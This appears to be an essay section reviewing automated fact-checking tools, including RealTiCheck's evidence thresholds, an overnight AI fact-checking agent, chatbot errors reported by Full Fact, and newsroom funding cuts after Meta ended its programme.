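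A ranking by importance would need explaining too. *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness* describes a prototype that lets fact-checkers rank claims by several factors. The 16 professionals who tried it set their priorities in a hierarchy, which suggests that they consider some factors only after others. If so, a single average score could mislead them. For example, a post with nothing to check might still rank high because its huge audience offsets its low score on checkability.

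### RealTiCheck and claims less than a day old

In November 2026, Arya and colleagues published a study of how well software handles the claims that reach a newsroom each morning. Their system, RealTiCheck, searches the web for news about a claim and uses language models to assess whether the evidence supports it. Over six days, seven professional fact-checkers judged 174 claims that were less than 24 hours old, using the evidence available at the time. The researchers then compared RealTiCheck's verdicts with those of the fact-checkers.

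RealTiCheck combines its sources using an evidence threshold, the share of the evidence that must support a claim before the system counts it as supported. Suppose it finds eight articles about a rumoured resignation, and three (37.5%) support the rumour. The system would count the rumour as supported with a threshold of 25%, but not with a threshold of 75% or a simple majority vote.

With a 25% threshold, RealTiCheck had an F1 of 0.83 on supported claims. With a 75% threshold, it had a precision of 0.88, so fact-checkers did not support about one in eight of the claims it accepted. Arya and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold to suit the situation, aiming for few false positives on an ordinary day and high recall during a major event. They were surprised that majority voting often did worse than a threshold. One possible reason is that early articles about an event leave out many details,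 so an article that does not confirm a claim is only weak evidence against it.

On claims where the fact-checkers all agreed, F1 rose to 0.87. This suggests that some of the software's apparent mistakes on the other claims were in cases where the fact-checkers also disagreed. It doesn't show that the software itself improved, because the unanimous claims were probably easier and their labels were more reliable.

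How impressive 0.83 is depends on how many of the claims were supported. If 70% were, a program that called every claim supported would have an F1 of 0.82. A newsroom looking for falsehoods also needs to know how well the system recognises claims that aren't supported. On existing benchmarks, where the researchers gave both classes equal weight, RealTiCheck had an average F1 of 0.81.

The verdict "not supported" is also ambiguous, because it can apply to a false rumour or to a true story that no newspaper has covered yet. The fact-checkers whom Warren and colleagues interviewed treat these cases differently, and when evidence is missing they ask an official or an academic for it. If they still find nothing, some abandon the claim, while others publish that result because, as one put it, "the lack of information is also information". For a claim that is only hours old, software would be more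 useful if it reported that the evidence is missing and suggested who might have it.

RealTiCheck's sources could also deter fact-checkers from using it. Restricting the search to mainstream news improved its benchmark score by 5.9%, keeping only relevant documents by 14.7%, and doing both by 19.1%. But the interviewees wanted court documents, official data and original recordings, and one avoided citing news articles because they add interpretation. News may be the best evidence available on the first day, but ten articles that repeat one agency report are a single source, and counting them separately could push a claim over the threshold.

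Arya and colleagues also assess RealTiCheck as a triage tool, but they use the fact-checkers' verdicts as the standard. A verdict can show that a claim lacked support, which is one reason to check it first, but not whether the claim was important enough to spend time on.

### Is manual fact-checking over?

Mike Caulfield, who has been building automated fact-checkers for eight years, thinks these tools have already replaced manual fact-checking. In *Manual fact-checking is over* (2026), he describes tuning an AI agent on a couple of hundred examples, then running it overnight on 82 photographs from X. By morning it had written a short fact check of each one.

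One picture supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying a video game together in 2004. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said they had known each other for about two years. It also identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them, but the Xbox edition was not sold in North America until June 2005. For a picture of the wrestler and actor John Cena in a red dress, the agent found the original photograph, in which Cena wore a black T-shirt and a checked skirt on a film set.

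Caulfield read all 82 checks and called them brilliant, but wrote that they need human validation. Caulfield expects fact-checking to thrive as a profession and predicts that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely automated process that handles claims in batches.

The examples are impressive and show software doing more than the 2024 interviewees expected. But Caulfield both built the agent and judged its work, and the post gives no error rate. Many of the checks also drew on older fact checks. Caulfield considers this normal and valuable, but it means the agent partly depends on work that journalists have already published.

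In August, Full Fact (2026) reported that several AI chatbots gave its journalists misinformation when asked about fake content and false claims circulating online. This happened both before and after Full Fact had written about the claims, so a published fact check did not guarantee a correct answer.

The two results are compatible, because a carefully designed system can do well where a general chatbot fails. Caulfield tuned an agent for one type of task and let it run overnight, while Full Fact tested chatbots that anyone might ask a quick question. In both reports, a person has to notice errors, and readers who ask a chatbot may not know enough to do that.

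Neither tests how well the tools choose what to check. Caulfield collected the 82 photographs before the agent started, and Full Fact's journalists chose the claims they asked about. To test selection, Caulfield could give the agent everything posted on X in a day, ask it for the 82 items most in need of a check, and compare its list with an editor's.

Even so, quick automated checking could make selection easier, because a claim's potential for harm depends partly on how false it is. If software drafted verdicts overnight, an editor could choose among claims knowing the likely verdict on each. Reviewing the drafts would then become the bottleneck. At ten minutes each, 82 drafts would take almost 14 hours, so the editor would still have to decide which to read first.

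### Who selects the claims, and who pays?

The software has improved, but many newsrooms have lost money. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme, which had paid professionals to rate posts, and turn to notes written by users, similar to those on X. According to Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026), nearly half of the more than 100 fact-checkers surveyed by the International Fact-Checking Network saw their revenue fall in 2025, and more than a third cut staff.

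Most fact-checking projects have nevertheless continued. An earlier Reporters' Lab census found fact-checkers in 116 countries, working in more than 70 languages. Even in the United States, one nationwide effort had signed up three local newsrooms that year and planned to add four more. Fact-checkers there can still investigate Facebook posts, but Meta no longer pays them to do so, which probably makes other work, such as checking local politicians, more attractive. A count of organisations can't show whether they have shifted to such work.

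With user notes, volunteers make the first choice of what to check, and they write about whatever catches their attention. This could greatly change the mix of claims, judging by another system in which users choose. Wack and Warren report that 51.4% of Grok's verdicts on posts that X users had asked about were "true", compared with 8.0% of professional fact-checkers' verdicts on about 118,000 claims, which 39 organisations checked between 1995 and 2025. The professional fact-checkers' share fell from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024.

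Grok may rate posts as true more readily than professional fact-checkers do, which would explain part of this gap. But professionals also mostly publish checks of false claims, whereas users ask about posts they are unsure of, many of which are accurate. A claim detector trained on professionals' published checks would therefore poorly predict what users want checked.

The loss of Meta's money also affects which fact-checkers can buy software. Full Fact charges for its tools, and the interviewees in Poland, Nigeria and India had trouble with costs even before the American programme ended. A newsroom that has just cut staff has less money to spend on help with monitoring, even though it needs more of it. Free tools are an alternative, but they can disappear, as CrowdTangle did.

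### What fact-checkers asked for and what they have

Most of the requests in the interviews concern claims that somebody can check. Harmful posts with nothing to check need a different response, which some tools could support. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of misinformation written by language models, includes a prompt that scores an article's checkability from 1 (pure opinion or unverifiable rhetoric) to 5 (dense with claims that evidence could refute). A newsroom or platform could add a separate rating for harm and send moderators the posts that score low on checkability and high on harm. The labels for harmful and attention-worthy tweets in the 2022 CheckThat! competition could help developers train the harm rating.

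Other projects try to respond before a particular claim appears. News Machines' *How Full Fact scales human fact checking with AI* describes software that identifies a harmful narrative in one country, such as a story blaming the government for a flood, and predicts similar claims elsewhere. Fact-checkers can then publish an explanation when forecasters expect heavy rain. Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation* (2026) presents a tool that responds to election rumours in real time by giving voters accurate information.

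Some fact-checking doesn't depend on individual claims. *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking* (2022) distinguishes short-term work on claims from long-term fact-checking centred on advocacy. Claim detectors mainly help with the short-term work.

The table compares these needs with the available tools. The last row goes beyond what the interviewees asked for.

| Need | What exists | What is missing |
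|---|---|---|
| Less time spent on monitoring | Full Fact's claim labels, topic filters and matching | Independent measurements of time saved and claims missed |
| Help with setting priorities | A prototype with several factors; Full Fact's optional harm ranking | Proof that following a ranking prevents more harm |
| Affordable tools | Free tools and paid licences | Lasting funding for small newsrooms |
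| Support for local languages and accents | Full Fact's tools in three languages; some local transcription tools | Reliable transcription of African accents, among others |
| Reasons for each flag | Technical methods that show which words influenced a score | A short account in plain language, including what the software did not search |
| Original evidence | Systems such as RealTiCheck that search the news | Dependable use of court documents, official data and recordings |
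| A warning when evidence is missing | Research on recognising insufficient evidence | Advice on what is missing and whom to ask |
| A response to harmful posts with nothing to check | Checkability scores, harm labels and tools that answer rumours in advance | A link that passes such posts from the claim detector to moderators or to people who can answer the narrative |
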